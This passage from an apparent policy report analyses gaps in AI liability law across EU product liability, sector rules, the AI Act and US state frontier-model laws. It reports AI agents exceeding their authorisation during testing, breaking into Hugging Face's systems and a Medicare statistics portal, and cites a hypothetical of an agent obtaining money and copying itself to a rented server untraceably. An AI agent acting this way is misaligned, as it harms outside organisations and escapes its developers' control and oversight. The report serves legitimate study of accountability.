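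| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), and the law takes effect on December 9. Austria consulted on a draft until November 12 but had no government bill before parliament by December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Other countries may also have finished during the autumn.

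Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline can't sue a company under the directive itself. National judges must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. Neither is a good substitute for a clear right to sue the maker.

The directive generally prohibits countries from giving more or less protection than it does, but their draft laws still differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain there. Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order companies to create new documents. Finland's would limit such orders to how companies present existing evidence, and would rule out fines for refusing. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026)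 warns that claimants may shop around for the most favourable court. The choice of court would mainly affect procedure, though, because EU rules usually apply the law of the injured person's home country if the company marketed the product there.

### Harms outside the directive

Only individuals can claim under the directive, although an insurer that has paid for someone's treatment can take over that person's claim. The directive covers death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

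A teenager can therefore bring a claim if conversations with a chatbot lead to a diagnosed depressive illness, but not if they only make the teenager lonelier. If a child dies, the family may also have its own claim if national law allows it. Claimants would still have to prove a defect and causation, with the help of the Directive's presumptions.

The directive doesn't impose liability for discrimination, privacy violations or purely financial losses by themselves. A loan applicant wrongly refused by a bank's model, a job applicant ranked too low by a hiring tool, and someone whose AI agent makes a bad purchase therefore get no compensation under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses caused by its AI agent with the customer. The directive wouldn't change that, because it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries but not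 for purely financial losses.

### The AI Liability Directive and what remains without it

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over AI under national fault rules. Those rules can cover losses that product liability leaves out, but the claimant must prove that someone was careless. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes the proposal's main tool, a presumption of causation. The claimant would have to show that the defendant broke a relevant legal duty, that this probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output led to the damage. The court would then presume that the defendant's fault caused the output.

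Suppose a lender's software supplier carelessly skips a required test, and the model then rejects a creditworthy borrower. The borrower might be able to prove the missing test and the rejection, but not that one caused the other. The presumption would have supplied that causal link. It wouldn't have helped a borrower who couldn't identify a broken duty, so the proposal was more modest than the new product liability rules.

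The Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive on October 6, 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. In a debate in October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right negotiator Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The commissioner who defended the withdrawal also pointed to the new product liability rules. In an interview a few days before the debate, Brando Benifei, one of the lead negotiators of the AI Act, argued that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims (Soares (2026), *European Parliament Divided on How to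 Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He is right about compensation, and the product liability rules provide it only for the kinds of damage they cover.

For losses the directive doesn't cover, people have to rely on contracts, data protection and equality law, or national fault rules, all of which the directive leaves in place. The fault rules vary widely. French law allows claims for almost any loss caused by someone's fault, while German law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness unless the parties have a contract. Two people wrongly refused a loan because of the same model could therefore have different rights in France and Germany.

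The directive also leaves a gap for harm caused during testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) links renewed interest in liability to recent incidents in which AI agents reached outside organisations before any commercial release. A company isn't liable under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service (first used it commercially in the EU). A developer testing an unreleased agent in California could probably prove both. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament, wants a new liability law that also covers development and testing.

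## Harms that fall between the sectors

A developer testing an unreleased agent has sold nothing and has no patients, borrowers or job applicants. If the agent does damage, the rules for medicine, banking, hiring and defective products may all fail to apply. This is a gap in the strict sense, meaning a foreseeable harm for which no single rule passes all three tests of coverage, reach and force.

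Several rules can each pass a different test and still leave a person unprotected. Device law may cover a chatbot's answer about chest pain, but the FDA might not enforce it. A patient can enforce a hospital's duties in court, but only if a hospital was involved.

A gap in the law isn't necessarily one that legislators should close. The law deliberately leaves people to bear many foreseeable losses, such as those from following a bad tip in a newspaper.

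### Why general law might be enough

Looking at one sector at a time can make the law seem to have more gaps than it does. Criminal law, computer-misuse law, consumer protection law and negligence apply across industries without needing a definition of AI. *Keep Australians safe*, part of the Australian Government's national AI plan, likewise describes established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks and leaves each regulator to handle the harms in its own field.

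The aftermath of the Hugging Face hack in July 2026 lends this view some support. No sector regulator was responsible for experimental AI agents that broke into another company's computers, but state officials responded with powers they already had. By August 3, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general had demanded answers from OpenAI. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that the coalition told the company to keep its records and halt certain high-risk tests, citing possible violations of state and federal consumer law. Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, and in November California sued.

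How far general law helps depends a great deal on the kind of harm.

### Advice with no professional in between

When a hospital, bank or employer uses a model, the rules can bind at least that organisation. But someone who types a question into a general chatbot deals only with the developer. The Therapeutic Goods Administration's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) lists four national frameworks that affect medical AI in Australia: privacy law, consumer law, therapeutic goods law and the regulation of health practitioners. If a person with chest pain asks a chatbot for advice, the practitioner rules don't apply, because they bind registered professionals. Whether therapeutic goods law applies depends on the product's purpose, much as with device law elsewhere. Privacy law protects the person's data but not the quality of the answer, which leaves consumer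 law as the remaining framework.

Consumer law can help with many of these harms. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that the state accuses OpenAI of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. An attorney general can bring such a claim against the developer, because the developer did the marketing, whether or not the chatbot is a medical device. An injured user may also be able to sue for negligence. The person with chest pain therefore has some legal protection, but these remedies come after the harm, and none of them clearly required the developer to test the chatbot's medical answers beforehand.

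Suppose a self-employed plumber asks a chatbot whether a new van is tax-deductible, gets a wrong answer and has to pay a $3,000 penalty. The plumber probably has no claim against the chatbot's developer. Professional rules for tax advisers don't bind the developer, and product liability and negligence usually exclude purely financial loss. A deception claim is weak if the developer warns that the chatbot makes mistakes and never advertises it for tax advice.

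This gap is real but not new, since the plumber would have no better claim against the author of a bad tax guide. But the author of a guide writes for everyone, while the chatbot answered a question about the plumber's own van, as a paid adviser would, without anyone taking on an adviser's responsibility.

### An agent in a government computer

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending in an internal test. It gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

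OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell the government, according to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026). The company notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, through an inbox for security tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

The portal belonged to the health system, but health law had little to do with the problem. These are the main laws that might have applied:

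| Law | Whom it binds | How it applied to the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic goods law | Makers and sellers of medical products | It didn't, because the agent was not a medical product |
| Privacy law | Organisations that handle personal information | Probably not, because there is no sign that the agent reached personal information |
| Consumer law | Businesses, mainly in dealings with customers | Poor fit, because OpenAI had not sold or promised Services Australia anything in connection with the test |
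| Computer-misuse offence | Anyone, including people abroad | Only if a prosecutor could prove intent and knowledge |
| Negligence | Anyone who owes a duty of care | Possibly, for the cost of the clean-up, if a court accepted that OpenAI owed a duty |

The computer-misuse offence is the closest fit. It applies to anyone who intentionally causes access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie calls AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't have intent or knowledge in law. A prosecutor has to prove that the person or company that deployed it had both, which is very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw what the agent did.

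Australian criminal law addresses part of this problem by allowing a court to attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. But an employee, officer or agent must normally have committed the physical act, and an AI agent is not an agent in that legal sense. The prosecutor would have to argue that the staff who started the test caused the access themselves.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences". By November, OpenAI was not going to face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese didn't answer directly when a journalist asked whether the company had avoided charges because it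 had not technically broken the law.

The government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. The offence would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that does harm if the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Prosecutors would no longer have to find a person who intended the break-in, which is the main obstacle.

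Deciding what steps are reasonable would be the hard part. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That works for many tests, but not for an agent whose task is to look things up online. A court would have to decide how tightly the developer should have restricted the agent's actions online.

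The government also plans a regulator that can impose large penalties, and it may require companies to report incidents within a set time. It expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. Reporting is the clearest gap in this case. The organisation that held the data normally has to report a data breach, and here that organisation was the victim. American state laws on frontier models didn't fill the gap, because they require reports only of far more serious events.

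US computer-misuse law has much the same problem with intent. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes two former Justice Department lawyers who disagree. Michael Zweiback thinks prosecutors could use existing statutes against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the hacks. The main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, supports Raj's view. One of its offences covers recklessly causing damage, but only when someone has intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

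Negligence doesn't require intent, and it gets easier to prove with each incident, because a developer that repeats a test in the same conditions knows what can happen. But somebody has to sue, and Hugging Face has chosen not to, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). A company that depends on AI developers as partners and customers may have good commercial reasons not to sue them.

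So the defenders of general law are partly right about this kind of harm. Hacking law covers the act but probably doesn't make a developer liable if it didn't intend the act. A developer can be held liable for negligence only if a victim sues and proves a loss that the law compensates. California's lawsuit relies on a wider theory, public nuisance. If it succeeds, American governments will have a usable remedy without a new statute. Martin (2026) would rather not wait for the courts, and challenges AI companies in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* to propose a realistic system of legal accountability for what their agents do.

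### Ten employers, one mistake

Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject them is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it gives the same result each time, the chance is one in five.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to all ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects about 200 of them. If the errors are independent, the rejections are spread around and practically everyone gets through somewhere. If the employers share one model, the same 200 people are rejected everywhere and the other 800 get through everywhere. An audit of any one employer would give much the same result in both cases.

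Complete overlap is the extreme case, since employers' instructions differ and a model's scores vary. Using several models also reduces overlap. If five employers used one model and five used another, and the two models' errors were independent, the chance of all ten wrongly rejecting the same applicant would fall to one in 25.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. *Great Models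 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, and a multiple-choice test differs greatly from a hiring decision. But Kim and colleagues also included a CV-screening task, and its results were consistent with the theory that employers sharing a model reject the same applicants. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes, but if a shared model wrongly rejected only 5% of qualified people, it would still shut that 5% out of all ten jobs.

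Discrimination law helps if the people shut out disproportionately belong to a protected group. *Mobley v. Workday* is partly an attempt to use it against a supplier that screens for many employers. But the 200 people might instead have an unusual CV layout, or have spent their careers in an industry that no longer exists, and an American employer can generally reject someone for a bad reason, or for no reason, as long as the reason isn't illegal.

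General law doesn't fill this gap. Employers usually have no duty under negligence law to judge applicants competently. Consumer protection law is a poor fit because the applicant didn't buy the tool and may never have seen its advertising. Competition law would normally require an agreement among the employers, who may have chosen the same model without knowing that the others had. In the EU, an applicant may be able to ask for a person to reconsider a fully automated rejection, but would have to ask each of the ten employers separately, and each would see only its own mistake.

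Finance has an advantage here because a supervisor can look at many companies together. Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026) reports that Australia's prudential regulator reviewed banks, insurers and retirement funds and found that they relied too heavily on outside AI vendors. The regulator was concerned with the safety of those institutions, so it wasn't counting borrowers whom every bank had refused. But it could ask banks for that information, while nobody has a comparable view across employers.

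### Harm too large to pay for

The threat of liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $50 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, either because criminals misuse its model or because it loses control of an agent. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $50 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society and $25 million a year to the developer. If the safeguard cost $100 million a year, the developer would have no financial reason to pay for it.

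For smaller harms, the problem is instead that the developer is too rich for a proportionate fine to hurt. Bot Mutiny reports that Walsh wants executives to be criminally liable because he thinks it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". A penalty large enough to hurt a rich company would look out of proportion to an incident like the Medicare breach, whose direct effects Albanese called minor.

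Stricter liability would solve only part of this. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American law already has a suitable rule. A company that does something unusually dangerous, such as blasting with explosives, generally has to pay for the damage however careful it was. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer quoted by Tucker, compares a careless developer to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock the cage, though a tiger's owner is usually liable even if the cage was locked.

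Courts generally reserve this rule for activities that are uncommon and that stay dangerous despite reasonable care. Testing experimental agents that can hack might qualify, but a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use probably wouldn't. The rule would make it easier for victims to win, but it wouldn't give the developer more money to pay them. Compulsory insurance would help up to the policy's limit, but few insurers would cover a trillion-dollar loss.

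Criminal law adds little recourse against a developer when someone else misuses its model. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, and not those who "created something lawfully" that a criminal then changed. The criminal is liable but may be abroad or anonymous, and almost certainly can't pay for a disaster. Victims who sue for negligence have to persuade a court that the developer should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it.

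Timing is also a problem, since damages paid years later don't bring back people who died. A company facing bankruptcy may take more risks because it has less left to lose.

General law can sometimes be used earlier, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best current example. Boone (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. A court order prompted by a fairly small incident could prevent a much larger one. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. This doesn't answer the nuisance claim, but it does point to a weakness of the remedy, which is that a judge would be writing safety rules that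 OpenAI's competitors wouldn't have to follow.

All of these remedies also need a defendant. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October, would likewise hold companies liable when their agents hack other people's systems. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, asks what would happen if an agent obtained its own money, copied itself to a rented server and left no trace of who had launched it.

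Nobody has documented such a case, although Lopez thinks current technology would allow it. Whoever launched the agent might well be liable, but a victim who couldn't identify that person would have no one to sue. The Agent Name Service, a Linux Foundation project launched in November, is meant to make agents traceable to the people behind them, much as internet domain records help to identify who runs a website. It can help only with registered agents.

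## Rules placed on the model itself, and the dispute over whether they are needed

Sector rules and general law mostly apply once someone has used a model for a particular purpose or been harmed by it. The EU and three American states have also placed duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use the models. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about whether these duties are needed.

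### How the AI Act came to cover models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. The proposal used the EU's standard method for goods such as lifts and toys, in which the maker decides what a product is for, assesses the risks of that use and confirms before sale that the product meets legal requirements.

Most of the Act still works this way. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the current text defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. It is usually also high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness.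 The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data and test it against measures that fit its purpose.

A general-purpose model had no obvious place in this scheme. Its developer could truthfully say it intended the model for none of the listed purposes, even if customers later used it for several. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and the European Parliament then called for binding duties on such models. France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023. They argued that the risk lies in how AI is applied, not in the technology itself, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise reached a month later kept the purpose-based rules and added a separate chapter on models.

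### What developers owe under the Act

A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of free and open-source models are generally exempt from the first two duties.

Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. The developer must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. One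 way to show compliance is to follow a code of practice from July 2025, which concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions noted in May that the year's amendments would not delay enforcement.

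The duty to inform other companies helps most with the sector rules. An American bank or device maker has to negotiate for information about a model it rents. In the EU, the developer must give some of that information to any company that builds a system on the model, and the company can complain to the Commission if it doesn't get it.

### Turning a general model to a high-risk use

A company becomes the provider of a general-purpose AI system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, if a bank sets up a general chatbot to assess applicants for personal loans, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk credit system and takes on all of a provider's duties.

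The bank can test the system for that purpose, but the Act also requires relevant and sufficiently representative training data, and the bank can't check the data used to train the chatbot. It may not have to, because the data rules cover only test data when a company develops a system without techniques that involve training a model. A bank that only writes instructions can reasonably argue that it developed its system this way, although someone did train the model inside it.

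The chatbot's developer must cooperate with the bank and supply the necessary information, unless the developer clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A disclaimer can protect a developer here too, but the developer still has a separate duty to inform companies that build on the model. The outcome is less clear when a recruiter pastes 50 CVs into an ordinary chatbot, because the employer has changed only how it uses the tool.

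### What changed in 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, delayed them. Cooley reports that the regulation took effect on July 27. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by sector-specific law. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also expand the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office. This mainly affects systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

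Medical device makers wanted more than a delay. Most AI devices need an outside assessment, which automatically makes them high-risk and subject to both the AI Act and device law. The industry group MedTech Europe says in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it had asked for a single route through device law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Parliament had proposed moving devices to Section B of the Act's first annex, where most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly. The final text left them in Section A. Industrial AI did get an exemption after pressure from Germany, and AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* describes the exemption as freeing machinery from double regulation.

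The move would have changed less than the lobbying suggests. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices, says developers would have faced the same requirements after it, because the EU would have written them into device law. The certifiers may now need a new designation under the AI Act, which could slow them down. The move could still happen, since the Commission also proposed it in a separate reform of device law in December 2025, as Osborne Clarke explains. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that it can apply instead of parts of the AI Act.

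One amendment applies regardless of a system's intended purpose. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited the sale of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Even a provider that does not intend such output breaks this rule if the system's design or training makes that output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

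This test suits a general-purpose system much better than a test based on purpose does, because a disclaimer can't defeat it. Legislators could use similar wording for dangerous medical advice, though dangerous advice is much harder to define than a sexual image.

### Three state laws on frontier models

Three states have passed closely related laws: California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They cover "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

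| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing needed to operate in the state | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
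| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three require a large developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, including risk from models that it uses only internally. For each new frontier model, the developer must also publish the intended uses, any restrictions and a summary of its risk assessments. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

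"Catastrophic" here means that a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

None of the laws sets a safety level that a model must reach. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and says it relies on transparency. The state can fine a developer for not following the framework it wrote for itself, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. Even the Illinois audit checks compliance and internal controls, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak framework.

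Computing power is also a rough guide to danger. If better methods cut the computing needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations now would take 4 × 10²⁵ next year, and the state laws would no longer cover it. It would stay above the EU's threshold for another year after that. The California Legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

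### Which gaps these laws fill

The state laws do little about everyday harm. The EU's law does more, but its high-risk duties haven't started yet.

| Gap in sector and general law | EU AI Act | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from a chatbot with no professional involved | Partly, mainly if the chatbot is a medical device or has another high-risk purpose | No |
| Damage by an agent that its developer is still testing | Mostly not, because the Act excludes research and testing before release | Partly, because they cover internal use, but only for catastrophic risks |
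| One model's mistake repeated by many employers | Partly, because hiring tools are high-risk, but each provider checks only its own tool | No |
| Harm too large for the developer to pay for | Partly, through safety duties and large fines | Partly, through published frameworks and small fines |

The EU AI Act's exclusion for testing doesn't cover tests "in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as tests of a system "for its intended purpose". An experimental agent may not have an intended purpose, so testing one on the live internet may still be excluded from the Act.

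The size of the fines matters most for very large harms. In the earlier invented example, a developer worth $50 billion would have to spend $100 million a year on a safeguard that reduces its expected liability by only $25 million. A first state penalty of at most $1 million hardly changes that. If the developer's turnover is $20 billion, an EU fine could reach $600 million, and a 12.5% chance of that fine each year would make the safeguard worth buying.

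The New York and Illinois laws do not give injured people a right to sue, but they preserve existing remedies. A claimant in a negligence case might use a developer's published framework as evidence of the precautions the developer considered reasonable.

### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can override state law, but it has not yet done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told several agencies to look for ways to override them.

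The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order alone cannot do this, but a binding federal regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency the necessary power.

The most detailed federal proposal is a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would suspend state laws on AI development. If so, it would displace the three frontier laws but might leave in place state rules on how employers use AI. In exchange, the federal government would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI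 Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which also reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also objected, saying the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three state laws "essentially a national framework". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and few developers would want to withdraw from all of them. The Illinois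 law would let developers comply by following equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules require audits at least as strict as its own.

### The case for regulating uses

The argument against rules on models has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Harm arises when someone uses a model, not when a developer trains it.
2. Sector regulators have the expertise to judge those uses.
3. Rules on the model burden all of its uses, including harmless ones.
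4. Lawmakers should therefore regulate uses and leave models alone.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng defended the first premise in 2024 by comparing AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI companies, put its position in the title of *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in 2024, he similarly objected that it covered large models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

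The first premise is true of most harms in medicine, lending and hiring. It doesn't fit the Medicare breach, where the developer's own test caused the harm. It also doesn't show where prevention works best. Faulty brakes hurt people only when someone drives the car, but it is still better to fix them at the factory.

MedTech Europe's request for a single route through device law relies mainly on the second premise. The FDA's proposed competency tests support that premise, because they draw on medical knowledge that a general AI regulator wouldn't have. But expertise is of little use to the public if the regulator doesn't apply it. American bank supervisors left generative AI out of their model guidance, and the EEOC stopped investigating disparate impact.

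Whether the third premise holds depends on the rule. A law that made every model break off distressing conversations would hurt novelists and nurses for no good reason. Most users would never notice a duty to publish a safety framework, which changes none of the model's answers but does cost the developer money. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer just above the states' $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with $50 billion.

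Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. The premises support having sector rules, but they would rule out rules on models only if sector rules were enough by themselves.

### The case for regulating models

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Only developers can find and fix some of a model's faults.
2. Deployers lack the information to control the risks themselves.
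3. Some harms belong to no sector.
4. Developers therefore need legal duties of their own.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that a released model can spread quickly, so checks must begin with the developer. The same year, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, urged the EU not to regulate only at the application stage and not to let developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The California Legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently to protect the public. Anthropic, which would have to comply, endorsed the bill.

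The first premise is strongest for training data and for abilities that a developer discovers internally. It is weaker for ordinary behaviour, which a bank can test from outside. But a deployer that finds a problem can't always fix it with instructions, as Weissman and colleagues' experiment showed.

The second premise is well supported, but it mainly justifies a duty to share information, which the AI Act imposes. The state laws instead require disclosure to the public and to state officials, and they focus on catastrophic risk, so a bank would learn little from these disclosures about how a model assesses borrowers.

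Accidents in testing and harms too large to pay for are good examples of the third premise, but that premise justifies only rules that address such harms. The 200 qualified people whom ten employers reject because of one model also have no regulator, and the state laws do not help them.

### Proposals that combine the two

The conclusions of the two arguments are compatible if rules on models require only what deployers can't do. The AI Act tries to do this by giving developers duties about the model and other companies duties about its uses. New York and Illinois do it more simply, by stating that their laws add to existing duties without replacing them.

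In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model or its use. The rules might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, and would cover its practices as a whole. This avoids relying on a computing threshold, which better training methods can make obsolete, and would cover an experimental agent before release. The states' laws partly take this approach by using a revenue threshold, but they still apply only to companies and models that also pass the computing threshold. A spending threshold would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply.

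A sector regulator could also set rules for the model itself without a general AI law. One way would be to make the FDA's proposed master file compulsory for any model inside a medical device. Bank supervisors could require something similar. An equivalent for hiring would need a new law, because no agency approves hiring tools before employers use them.
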